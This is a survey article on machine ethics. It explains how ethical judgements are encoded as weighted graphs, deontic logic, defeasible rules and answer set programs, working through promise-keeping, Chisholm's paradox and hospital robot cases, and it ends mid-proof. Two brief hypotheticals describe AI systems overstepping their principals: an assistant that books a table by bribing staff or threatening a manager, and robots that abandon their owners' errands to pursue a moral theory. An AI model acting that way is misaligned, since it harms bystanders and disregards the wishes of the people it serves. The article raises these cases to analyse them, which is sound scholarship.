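# Encoding ethical judgement as graphs and formal logic in artificial intelligence

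## What it means to encode an ethical judgement

Encoding an ethical judgement means writing it as a formal structure, such as a set of logical formulas or a graph, from which a computer can work out whether an action is required, permitted or forbidden. Most of this work belongs to machine ethics, a field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots and whose researchers first met at a symposium in 2005. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) gives an engineering reason for it. Hundreds of engineers contribute parts to a large system, and often nobody fully understands how the parts will interact, so the designers cannot predict what the system will do in situations they did not foresee. They therefore want the system to be able to assess its own options.

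### The ethical theories in outline

Normative ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies which actions are right and by what criteria. Metaethics studies the foundations of those criteria, including where moral principles come from and whether moral claims can be true. A designer can leave the metaethical questions open but has to take some position in normative ethics, because the formulas must have some content. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), adds descriptive ethics, the study of how people actually judge. Most large datasets of moral judgements belong to descriptive ethics.

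Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone it affects.

Deontologists hold that an action is right when it conforms to the moral rules or duties that apply to it. Some duties, such as a parent's duties to their own child, bind a particular person, and others protect the rights of anyone the action affects.

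Virtue ethicists start from character. They ask what a person with virtues such as justice, courage and temperance would do in the situation.

The philosopher W. D. Ross held a fourth view, and much of machine ethics borrows from it. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that there are several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing one's wrongs, doing good and not injuring others, and that no single principle underlies them all. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act without settling the matter. One's actual duty depends on how all of them weigh in the circumstances.

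Even the number of these duties is open to dispute, so anyone who turns the theory into a program has to choose a list. Ross listed seven kinds but did not claim the list was complete, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives five as basic.

### Tasks, encodings and graphs

An *ethical task* consists of a described situation and a set of options. Solving it means giving a verdict on each option and, ideally, the reason for that verdict. The verdict is the option's *deontic status*, which is whether it is required, permitted or forbidden. An option is required when it is permitted and every alternative is forbidden.

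An *encoding* is a formal structure that represents an ethical task, together with a procedure that computes the verdict from that structure. A diagram of moral considerations may help a reader think, but a machine also needs the procedure to get a verdict from it.

Many encodings are *directed graphs*, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). A directed graph is acyclic if no path of arrows returns to its start. The nodes may stand for facts, options, values or arguments, and an arrow may mean "causes", "counts in favour of" or "attacks", depending on the encoding. Other encodings consist of formulas, often in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition.

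### A promise and a rescue

A case from Ross illustrates the parts. A person has promised to meet a friend at a certain time for some trivial purpose, and on the way comes upon a stranger injured in an accident. Ross was certain he would be justified in breaking the engagement to help.

The encoding contains three facts and two options. The facts are that the agent made the promise, that the stranger is hurt and the agent can help, and that there is no time to do both. The options are to keep the appointment or to stop and help. The lack of time is easy to forget because a human reader assumes it. Without that fact there is no conflict, and the agent should do both.

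A directed graph with four nodes can represent most of this case. One arrow runs from the promise to "keep the appointment" and has a weight of 2. Another runs from the injury to "help" and has a weight of 9. The lack of time is encoded as a condition that the agent takes exactly one option. The procedure adds up the weights of the arrows into each option and forbids every option except the one with the highest total. Helping is therefore required and keeping the appointment is forbidden, and a reader can see from the arrows that this is because the injury counts more heavily for helping than the promise counts for going to meet the friend. The promise's arrow remains in the graph even though it is outweighed, which fits Ross's view that a prima facie duty is an objective feature of the situation, not an appearance that disappears on closer inspection.

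The numbers, however, are an invention, since Ross gave no scale. He thought that a person studies the situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing. He answered the objection that this leaves no principle for deciding by saying that his rivals have the same problem, since someone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also relies on an opinion about which is the greater good. That may be a fair reply to other philosophers, but it does not help a programmer, who still needs a basis for entering a 2 and a 9.

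Rules without weights have a different problem, which is that they can forbid every available action. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) defines a directive as a function n(s, a) that takes a situation s and an action a and returns "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligatory" (or nothing, if the directive doesn't apply). A designer might write two directives, one against breaking promises and one against leaving injured people without help. In this case, the promise directive forbids helping and the rescue directive forbids keeping the appointment. The set of acceptable actions is then empty, which Sileno and Zurek call an unresolved normative conflict.

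Ranking rescue above promise-keeping gives the right answer for the trivial appointment, but a bad one if the promise was to bring a diabetic their insulin and the stranger has a grazed knee. Reversing the ranking corrects the insulin case but gives the wrong answer for the appointment. Ross held that promises normally come before benevolence and give way only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. No fixed ranking of the two rules can express that, so the designer has to write the conditions into the rules or go back to weights.

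Ross used the case to contrast his account with two others. Kant allowed no exception to the duty to keep a promise, even to relieve distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, in their "ideal utilitarianism", held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, and counted pleasure as one good among several. To distinguish all three accounts, Ross needed a second version of the case, in which keeping the promise and helping someone else would do exactly the same amount of good.

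| Account | What the structure holds | Trivial promise, serious injury | Equal good either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, as Ross reads him | A rule of promise-keeping that never yields to the relief of distress | Keep the appointment | Keep the promise |
| Ideal utilitarianism | The total good that each option produces | Help | Either is permitted |
| Ross | Several duties, weighed in the circumstances | Help | Keep the promise |

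### Four questions about an encoding

Disputes over whether a machine can "do ethics" often conflate four questions: whether the encoding gives the right verdicts, whether it gives them for the right reasons, whether a machine can compute it, and who supplies its content. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to any of the others.

Verdicts are right or wrong by some standard. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) defines a system as more ethical, relative to a moral standard X, when a larger share of its behaviour across the settings its designers intend is consistent with X. A high score on a set of test cases thus shows that the system agrees with whoever judged the cases. The score also depends on which cases are chosen. The utilitarian and Rossian encodings would both get full marks on a test made up only of trivial promises and serious injuries,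 although they give different verdicts on other cases.

That disagreement is about reasons. The utilitarian helps the stranger because helping does more good, while Ross helps because relieving distress is the weightier duty in this case. One can check which reasons an encoding uses by changing a fact and running it again. If the promise is deleted from the equal-good version, only the Rossian verdict should change. Baum draws a related distinction between an action's outcome and its execution. For example, a software assistant might book the restaurant table its owner asked for by bribing the staff or threatening the shift manager. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), wanted machines that act from ethical principles and not merely according to them. He proposed to judge a robot's competence chiefly by the justifications it can offer, because people disagree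 about verdicts too often for comparing decisions to settle the question. This is the best argument for encodings with a visible structure, but it holds only where the justification reports the steps that produced the verdict, since a persuasive defence composed afterwards would also pass Moor's test.

Whether a machine can compute the verdict depends on how much work the encoder has already done. Allen and colleagues complained that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none, and that some look intractable because the consequences of any action go on without limit. Yet the program Jeremy, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2005, easily computes a utilitarian verdict. For each person an option affects, it multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 down to −2) by its duration and its probability,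 then adds up the results. Suppose the stranger, left alone, will probably suffer badly for ten days, which scores −2 × 10 × 0.9 = −18. The friend's brief enjoyment of the meeting adds 0.1, so keeping the appointment scores −17.9. With help, the stranger's pain is milder and scores −1 × 10 × 0.9 = −9. The friend's annoyance subtracts 0.1, so helping has the higher total, −9.1.

The sum is trivial because the user has already supplied the forecast, as Zhong and colleagues make clear in their account of the program. Tracing the consequences is the intractable part, and it was done outside the machine or not at all. Moor answered those who despair at this point that people have no algorithm for ethics either, yet manage to act ethically, and that a robot with an equivalent procedure need not be perfect to be competent. His answer is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody can say what the human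 procedure is.

The word "values" is ambiguous, which complicates the question of who supplies the content. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that it may mean what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that one can reasonably defend, and that we learn about the two in different ways. A survey can establish preferences. For example, the Moral Machine experiment collected over 40 million decisions from the public in an online survey about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars, but no number of decisions would by itself make the majority's choice defensible.

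Encoding an ethical judgement also involves deciding whose instructions count. Allen and colleagues asked whether a good household robot should rush to a stranger's aid when this delays its owner's errand, and whether the owner should be able to choose the setting. This is nearly the promise case, with a robot acting for the owner. Baum offers a more extreme thought experiment, in which humanity has agreed on the true moral theory and installed it in every robot. Robots sent out for the weekly shopping never return, because the theory requires them to dig wells and weave mosquito nets for the world's poorest. On this view, moral agreement would still leave open how much weight to give an owner's wishes or the law.

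### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Content can enter a machine by broadly two routes, which Gips distinguished in 1991, as did Allen and two co-authors in 2000. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach set out the threefold division that the field still uses and observed that different strategies call for different criteria of success.

In a *top-down* approach, designers express an ethical theory or a set of rules in software and use it to rank the options. Allen and colleagues noted in 2006 that engineers will tend to see this ethical content as one more set of constraints. They also noted that the engineer's choice between hard constraints, which the program never violates, and soft ones, which it may relax for the sake of other goals, matches the philosopher's distinction between absolute and prima facie duties. In a *bottom-up* approach, the system learns the content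 from examples or rewards, somewhat as a child learns what is acceptable without a theory. Allen and colleagues remarked that this process is unreliable even at producing moral human beings. A *hybrid* approach combines the two.

For the promise case, a top-down designer would choose the weights 2 and 9 by reflection. A bottom-up designer would train a learning program on a few thousand judged cases and might never write the word "promise". A hybrid designer could fix the list of duties in advance and let the program infer from judged cases how much each one counts. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, thought that sophisticated moral machines might need such a combination, along with capacities other than reasoning, such as empathy and an understanding of other minds. The case for staying top-down rests mainly on control. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches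 in machine ethics* gives two motives for the top-down approach: people can predict what the machine will do and scrutinise how it decided.

Moor's classification sorts machines by what they do with ethical content, regardless of its source. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent*, such as a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money, has ethical considerations built into its design but does no ethical reasoning. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the main example is a normal adult human.

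The encodings in this field are meant to produce explicit agents. For Moor, an explicit agent need not be built top-down. He thought a hand-written program was perhaps the best way to give a robot ethical knowledge, but he also allowed for a trained neural network or an evolutionary algorithm.

### How surveys divide the field

Zhong and colleagues sort the literature by where the ethical guidance comes from, how the system makes decisions and how researchers evaluate the result. For the method of decision, they keep the 2005 division and subdivide it. Top-down work is mostly logic-based or utility-based. Bottom-up work reasons from stored cases, learns from labelled examples or learns from rewards. The main hybrid technique is inductive logic programming, in which a program infers logical rules from judged cases. They admit that the sorting is partly subjective and that two competent readers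 may classify the same system differently. They find logic-based systems the easiest to trace and explain, but note that people had to write all the relevant information into them by hand and that few had been fully implemented in real settings.

*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment (2023)* arranges the field as a continuum, from rules fixed entirely in advance to behaviour learned with no stated principle, rather than as separate categories. It places most popular techniques near one extreme or the other, with language models trained on human feedback at the learned end.

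Sileno and Zurek look at the computational role of the content rather than its origin. They model norms as constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and values as quantities to increase, which an action promotes to a greater or lesser degree. Their basic agent picks the highest-value action that the norms allow. Obliging the agent to take the best option in every situation turns a value into a norm, but this loses information because the obligation specifies helping the stranger, not how much worse the alternative was.

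## Obligations written as logic

Deontic logic treats "it ought to be that" as an operator that attaches to a statement, much as "not" does. A designer writes the norms and facts of an ethical task as formulas, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) derives the verdicts. The basic system is standard deontic logic (SDL). Many later systems exist because SDL can't properly handle cases where somebody fails to do what they ought to do.

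### Standard deontic logic

SDL adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. If p stands for "the agent helps the stranger", Op means that it ought to be the case that the agent helps. Prohibition and permission are defined using O. With ¬ for "not", p is forbidden when O¬p is true and permitted (Pp) when O¬p is false.

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give the principles that SDL adds to ordinary logic:

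- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case too.
- **D:** ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Obligations cannot conflict, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

SDL does not include the principle Op → p because what is obligatory may not happen, whereas what is necessarily true is true. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, give the example of a driver who is obliged to pay a parking fine but does not pay it.

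The semantics of SDL is a directed graph. Its nodes are possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. An arrow from world w to world v means that v is ideal by the standards that hold at w. Op is true at w when p is true at every world w has an arrow to, and Pp is true at w when p is true at one or more of those worlds.

Suppose in the actual world the agent walks past the injured stranger. Two arrows lead from this world to ideal worlds. In one, the agent helps and then phones the friend to apologise, and in the other, the agent helps and doesn't phone. Helping is therefore obligatory and phoning is merely permitted. Walking past is forbidden, even though the agent does it.

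Axiom D corresponds to seriality, the property that every world in the graph has at least one arrow leaving it. If a world had no outgoing arrows, any statement would hold trivially at all the worlds reached from it, so Op and O¬p would both be true at that world.

This axiom makes SDL a poor fit for Ross's prima facie duties. If a designer writes both "the agent ought to keep the appointment" and "the agent ought to help", and adds that nobody can do both, the formulas contradict each other because no world is left for the arrows to reach. O can therefore express only the final verdict, not a duty that another duty outweighs. The axiom also assumes, without argument, that there are no genuine moral dilemmas.

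The same definitions yield a smaller graph, the square of opposition, whose nodes are the statements Op, O¬p, Pp and P¬p. Its edges record logical relations, such as that Op implies Pp, that Op contradicts P¬p, and that Op and O¬p cannot both be true. Logicians call such graphs Aristotelian diagrams. Given that helping is obligatory, a program can follow the edges to mark helping as permitted and the other two statements as false. Given only that helping is permitted, it can conclude that helping is not forbidden, but not whether it is obligatory. Graph algorithms do this efficiently on larger diagrams, in steps that a person can retrace, and one application covers a scenario under European data protection law. However, a diagram cannot supply the first true statement, and it relies on axiom D.

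### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known problem for SDL in 1963. It consists of four sentences, which *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) gives in roughly this form:

- It ought to be that Jones goes to the assistance of his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
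- Jones doesn't go.

The sentences seem perfectly compatible, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The third is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, meaning one that takes effect when somebody violates another obligation. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", SDL derives a contradiction in a few steps:

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | First sentence |
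| 2 | O(g → t) | Second sentence |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | Third sentence |
| 4 | ¬g | Fourth sentence |
| 5 | Og → Ot | Line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | Ot | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | Ot ∧ O¬t | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t) | Axiom D |

Lines 8 and 9 contradict each other. In the graph, every arrow from the actual world would have to lead to a world where Jones both tells his neighbours and does not tell them.

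Writing the two conditional sentences in the same form removes the contradiction, but it makes one of Chisholm's sentences redundant. If the second becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go, because a conditional with a false first part is automatically true. The intended moral rule doesn't follow from Jones's staying at home, so this formula doesn't express it. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, and so does O(¬g → t).

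The contradiction arises because the derivation uses two kinds of inference. The obligation in line 6 follows from another obligation, which Gupta and colleagues call deontic detachment. The obligation in line 7 follows from a fact, which they call factual detachment. Jones ought to call ahead in the ideal case, but ought not to now that he is staying at home.

A contradiction of this kind would ruin a working system, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Benzmüller and colleagues found the same pattern in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company must process personal data lawfully and must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. The researchers added an obligation to keep lawfully processed data, as a customer agreement might require, and the fact that a company had unlawfully processed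 the data of a man called Peter. When they wrote all this in SDL, their prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. It also proved that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought not to erase them, and that somebody ought to kill a woman called Mary.

### Conditional obligation and its price

The usual solution is a two-place operator, O(q/p), which means that q is obligatory given p. System E, developed by the logician Lennart Åqvist, ranks possible worlds from better to worse. O(q/p) is true when q holds at all the best worlds among those where p holds.

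Jones's case now has a consistent model. The best world is the one where he goes and tells his neighbours. The world where he stays at home and says nothing ranks second, and the worlds where he turns up unannounced or promises to come but stays at home rank below it. Going is obligatory, telling is obligatory given that he goes, and not telling is obligatory given that he stays at home. All of this remains true when he stays at home. Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote their data protection rules in system E, and their software found a model in which all the formulas are true and another in which nobody ought to kill Mary.

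The drawback is that factual detachment no longer works. If a user asks system E what the company ought to do with Peter's data, without stating a condition, the answer is based on the best worlds of all. The company processed the data lawfully in those worlds, so the answer is to keep the data. To get the instruction to erase, the user has to include the unlawful processing in the condition. A program cannot simply include every known fact, because O(p/p) is an axiom of system E. Given that Jones stays at home, the program would conclude that he ought to stay at home. Someone has to decide which facts count as settled and which are still up to Jones, because the logic does not determine this.

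Between 1997 and 2022, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a series of systems with axioms for which sets of worlds are obligatory in which contexts. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) shows that three of these axioms together have an absurd consequence, using the example of an exam in which a student can get A, B, C, D or F.

1. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.
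2. In each of these contexts, it follows that the grade ought to be "A or C", since only the part of an obligation that is possible in a context matters there.
3. An obligation that holds in two contexts also holds in their union. So given any grade from A to D, it ought to be A or C.
4. An obligation carries over to a narrower context if it can still be met there. So given B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
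5. In that context A is impossible, so the grade ought to be C.

A student who can't get an A therefore ought to get a C and not a B. Kjos-Hanssen checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, so the result does follow from the axioms, and the only question is which axiom to give up. The result doesn't follow in System E because step 4 is invalid there, where B is the best of the remaining grades.

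Kjos-Hanssen also worked out every possible model of the strongest version of the 1997 system, whose axioms had each looked reasonable on their own. In the only models with a substantive obligation, exactly one world is forbidden and the sole obligation is to avoid it. These models cannot represent even Jones's duty to go, which rules out both of the worlds in which he stays at home.

The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom Kjos-Hanssen quotes, thought that reasoning about the ideal and reasoning about what to do in the real world were "hard to reconcile in one logic" unless the logic handled them in separate parts. The problems with system E support this view, since its user has to separate the two kinds of reasoning partly by hand.

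### Rules that give way

Other systems start from an explicit list of norms instead of a set of worlds, and determine which norms apply to the facts. Many of these systems use *defeasible rules*, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides them. The program finds every rule whose condition the facts satisfy. If two of these rules have opposite conclusions, it keeps the stronger rule's conclusion.

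When Jones stays at home, the rule "if he goes, he ought to tell them" does not apply. The program concludes, without contradiction, that he ought to go and ought not to tell them. If the designer also lets one obligation trigger another, the duty to go triggers a duty to tell them. The designer then has to rank the rule for staying at home above the rule for going.

*Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) applies this method to a hospital's data processing, using the compliance checker Regorous. A general rule forbids processing personal data, and a stronger rule permits it if the patient has consented. Consent also triggers an obligation to keep proof of it for any auditor who asks.

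Defeasible rules have two drawbacks. Their conclusions are never final, since a new fact may trigger a stronger rule, and somebody has to rank the rules. In the hospital's case, the regulation names consent as a ground for processing, but no such text exists for most moral conflicts.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) rank moral properties by giving each a numerical priority. Protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50, privacy 40 and keeping commitments 30. To compare two actions, their program finds the highest priority at which the number of violated properties differs and prefers the action with fewer violations at that priority. If an attacker asks where somebody is, lying violates truthfulness but telling the truth endangers a life, so the program chooses the lie. It does this without an explicit rule that lying is allowed when it saves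 a life, and still records the lie as a violation. Drechsler and Plump also allow "hard" properties, such as non-discrimination, which no other consideration can outweigh. When two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports that the model does not determine which to choose.

Drechsler and Plump's scheme can handle the promise to bring a diabetic their insulin, because breaking it would count as endangering a life. This works only because someone has already judged, yes or no, whether each act endangers a life. An option that endangers a hundred people therefore ties with one that endangers a single person, and a lower priority, such as privacy, breaks the tie. The program could choose to endanger the hundred to protect one person's privacy. Drechsler and Plump concede that a total order may be too rigid, and they suggest thresholds and partial orders as possible extensions.

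### Two robots in a hospital

Despite its paradoxes, SDL can be useful for tasks where nobody breaks a rule. One example is a hospital case that Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello published in 2006. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) describe it in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, two robots look after two patients. One patient depends on life support, and ending it would provide organs for five other people. The other needs very costly pain medication, and delaying it would save the hospital money. The question is which ethical code the robots should follow.

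Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, rewrote the example in SDL. They gave each robot one possible action and compared four codes, called J, J\*, O and O\* (here O is only the name of a code). Four more formulas grade the outcomes. The best outcome is that neither robot acts. A delay alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst.

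| Code | Life support | Pain medication | Outcomes if the robots obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must end it | No instruction | Worse or worst |
| J\* | Must end it | Must delay it | Worst |
| O | No instruction | Must not delay it | Worse or best |
| O\* | Must not end it | Must not delay it | Best |

To test a code, Furbach and colleagues added a formula stating that some permitted world lacks the best outcome. If the prover shows that the whole set is then unsatisfiable, meaning that no model makes all the formulas true, the code guarantees the best outcome. Only O\* passed. Code O fails because it has no rule about life support, the kind of gap that a reader of a long code could easily miss. Two general-purpose reasoners, Hyper and Pellet, took 2.596 and 2.548 seconds respectively.

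The proof shows what follows from a code, not whether the code is right. The people who set up the example chose the grades, and a utilitarian who counted the five organ recipients might have reversed them. The guarantee also covers only robots that obey. If a designer added an instruction for the second robot in case the first had wrongly ended life support, the code would contain a contrary-to-duty obligation, and SDL could fail as it did with Peter's data.

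### One prover for many logics

Since every deontic logic so far has some defect, a designer may want to try several on the same problem. Writing a separate theorem prover for each would take much expert work. Benzmüller and colleagues built LogiKEy, a framework and method that avoids this by translating the logics into classical higher-order logic, whose formulas can generalise over properties and functions as well as individuals. Good provers for higher-order logic already exist, including Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III.

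The translation treats a statement as a property of worlds. "Jones goes" becomes the property of being a world where Jones goes. An operator is then a function from properties to properties, and its definition copies the semantics. For SDL, a world w has the property Op when every world that an arrow from w reaches has p. Postulating that the arrows are serial makes axiom D provable. For system E, O(q/p) means that q holds in every world that has p and is at least as good as every world that has p. System E takes about thirty lines of code. The user then writes ordinary deontic formulas, and the prover unfolds the definitions in the background.

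Benzmüller and colleagues also proved that the translation of system E is faithful, meaning a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Without such a proof, an odd answer might come from the translation rather than the logic.

LogiKEy has three layers: the logics, the ethical or legal theories written in them, and the applications. A problem at a higher layer can lead the designer to change a lower one. This was useful in the data protection experiment, where the designers reformulated the same few rules for a second logic and the obligation to kill Mary disappeared. The layered design also fits their view that the search for the most suitable deontic logic will stay open for some time.

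Higher-order logic is so expressive that no procedure can settle every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that many practical problems fall into fragments that a program can decide, and that their case studies ran quickly. They also report that their model-finding software never returned an answer for one logic of action over time, because that logic has only infinite models and the software looks only for finite ones.

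### Gewirth's argument on a computer

The most ambitious test of this approach concerned a complete moral argument. The philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed to derive a basic moral principle from the mere fact that someone acts for a purpose. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, summarise the main steps like this:

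1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. So every purposive agent has a right to theirs.

Standard deontic logic cannot express Gewirth's argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined one of the Carmo and Jones logics with quantifiers over individuals and properties, and with the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. The argument's last step needs Kaplan's logic because it moves from what any speaker must say about themselves to a claim about everyone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller defined a right as an obligation on all others not to interfere.

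The prover would not accept the argument as Gewirth had stated it, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add or change three premises:

- If an agent regards something as a necessary good, and it is possible, then the agent ought to pursue it.
- Somebody successfully interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is no longer possible.
- "Ought implies can" becomes "ought implies *ought to* can". If something ought to be so, then it also ought to be possible.

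With these in place, the argument is valid, and a standard laptop checks the whole proof in under a second. A model finder confirmed that the premises are consistent.

A valid argument can still have false premises, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they did not set out to defend Gewirth. The added premise about goodness takes the agent from valuing something to being obliged to pursue it. A sceptic about deriving morality from agency would object to that step and can now point to the line of the proof where it happens, which is progress for a disputed argument. The proof also depends on the choice of logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller called theirs immune to the known paradoxes, but it belongs to the family of logics in which Kjos-Hanssen has since derived the exam result.

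### Answer set programming

Answer set programming is a more practical route. It is a form of logic programming in which the designer writes rules and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that the rules support, called answer sets. A program may have one answer set, several or none. A standard rule about birds looks like this:

`flies(X) :- bird(X), not exception(X).`

The part after `:-` is the condition. The word `not` is default negation, which is true when the program cannot prove the statement that follows it. Strong negation has a separate symbol and requires a proof that the statement is false. Default negation makes the rule defeasible, because the program concludes that a bird flies unless it can prove that the bird is an exception, such as a penguin. A rule with nothing before `:-` is a constraint, and the solver discards any answer set that meets its condition.

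Gupta and colleagues represent obligations as constraints. The obligation that p becomes `:- not p`, which rules out every world where p is missing. They say this resolves the old paradoxes simply and elegantly. But "it ought to be that if q then p" and "if q, then it ought to be that p", the forms that Chisholm's second and third sentences take in SDL, become the same constraint. Gupta and colleagues distinguish them by whether the program checks q in the actual world or in the ideal one, so the programmer has to keep track of a difference that is no longer visible in the formula.

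Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, built a larger system from answer set rules. They objected that earlier programs stored the moral answer in the description of each case, for example by listing an action as "intentional killing". They divided the work among four models:

- The **action model** holds the facts and simulates what happens after each option.
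- The **causal model** traces which events are consequences of which actions.
- The **model of the Good** says which events are good or bad, and how much they weigh.
- The **model of the Right** turns all this into verdicts, according to a chosen moral theory.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so a designer can replace one moral theory with another without changing these models. The rule for act utilitarianism makes an action impermissible if some other action has a greater total weight. Another rule makes an action permissible if the program cannot show that it is impermissible.

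Berreby and colleagues' test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a serious disease. Out of 100 patients, treatment Alpha cures 15 and kills 20. Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of those it cures survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. They ran the case with two accounts of the Good. In one, the doctor values helpfulness, so a cure is good, a death is bad and an unchanged patient is neither. In the other, the doctor respects the right to life, and every patient whose right is not violated counts as good.

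| Theory of the Right | Permitted if the Good is helpfulness | Permitted if the Good is respect for the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| The worst consequence must be no worse than that of any other option | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits must not fall short of costs | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| No action may cause a death | None | None |

The verdict of act utilitarianism reverses when the definition of good changes, even though the facts and the rule stay the same. If good means helpfulness, the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. If it means the right to life, the unchanged patients also count, and the totals are 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. A debate about whether machines should be utilitarian would miss this, because most of the disagreement here is about what counts as good.

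The ban on causing deaths forbids all three treatments, so the doctor has no permitted option. That result depends on leaving "treat nobody" off the list of options. The framework also includes the principle of double effect and Kant's rule against using people merely as means, both of which depend on how an action brings about its effects.

Members of the same Paris group have since applied answer set programming to lying. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) encodes a version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist interrogators in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo, where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but he lies, saying first that Ramon is in Madrid and later that he is in the cemetery. By chance Ramon is in the cemetery, and the interrogators find and kill him.

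The program stores what Pablo believes separately from what is true, so it can distinguish a lie that is false from one that happens to be true. A strict rule of honesty forbids both. A utilitarian rule based on actual results permits the Madrid lie and forbids the cemetery lie. The philosopher Benjamin Constant held, against Kant, that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and a rule based on this view permits both lies.

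Icard and colleagues write Constant's view as a duty of honesty with an explicit exception for murderous questioners, whereas Drechsler and Plump would use a ranking. In one variant, Icard and colleagues replace the interrogators with a friend who secretly wants to kill Ramon, and delete the fact that the questioner is a murderer. The exception no longer applies, so the lie becomes impermissible. A second version of the duty, which excuses a lie whenever honesty would lead to something worse, still permits it. An explicit exception is easy to read and check, but it covers only the situations its author thought of.

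### Judging the purpose as well as the act

In all these systems the designer supplies the moral content as norms, priorities or weights. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to do without most of this input. His logic, FULL ("Formula of the Universal Law Logic"), is named after Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is an act together with its purpose. FULL's deontic operators apply to maxims, so the same act can be permissible for one purpose and impermissible for another.

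Olson follows the "practical contradiction" reading of Kant, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard have defended. On this reading, a maxim is impermissible if its act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. FULL has operators for what an agent wills, what an act causes, and doing an act for a purpose. Three of its rules are that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, that whoever wills something wills what follows from it, and that whoever acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of that purpose.

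In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and plans to get it from Jan by promising to repay it, which she does not intend to do. To form the universal law, FULL replaces the names in her maxim with variables. The result is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The proof also needs three background facts. Somebody else wants travel money too, a promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. It then runs as follows:

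1. Karli wills the universal law. Since somebody else wants travel money, she wills a world in which people make false promises.
2. In that world nobody believes promises to repay, so her promise does not bring in money. Karli wills this too, because it follows from what she wills.
3. Karli also wills to act on her own maxim, so she wills that her promise does bring in money.
4. She therefore wills both a thing and its opposite. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

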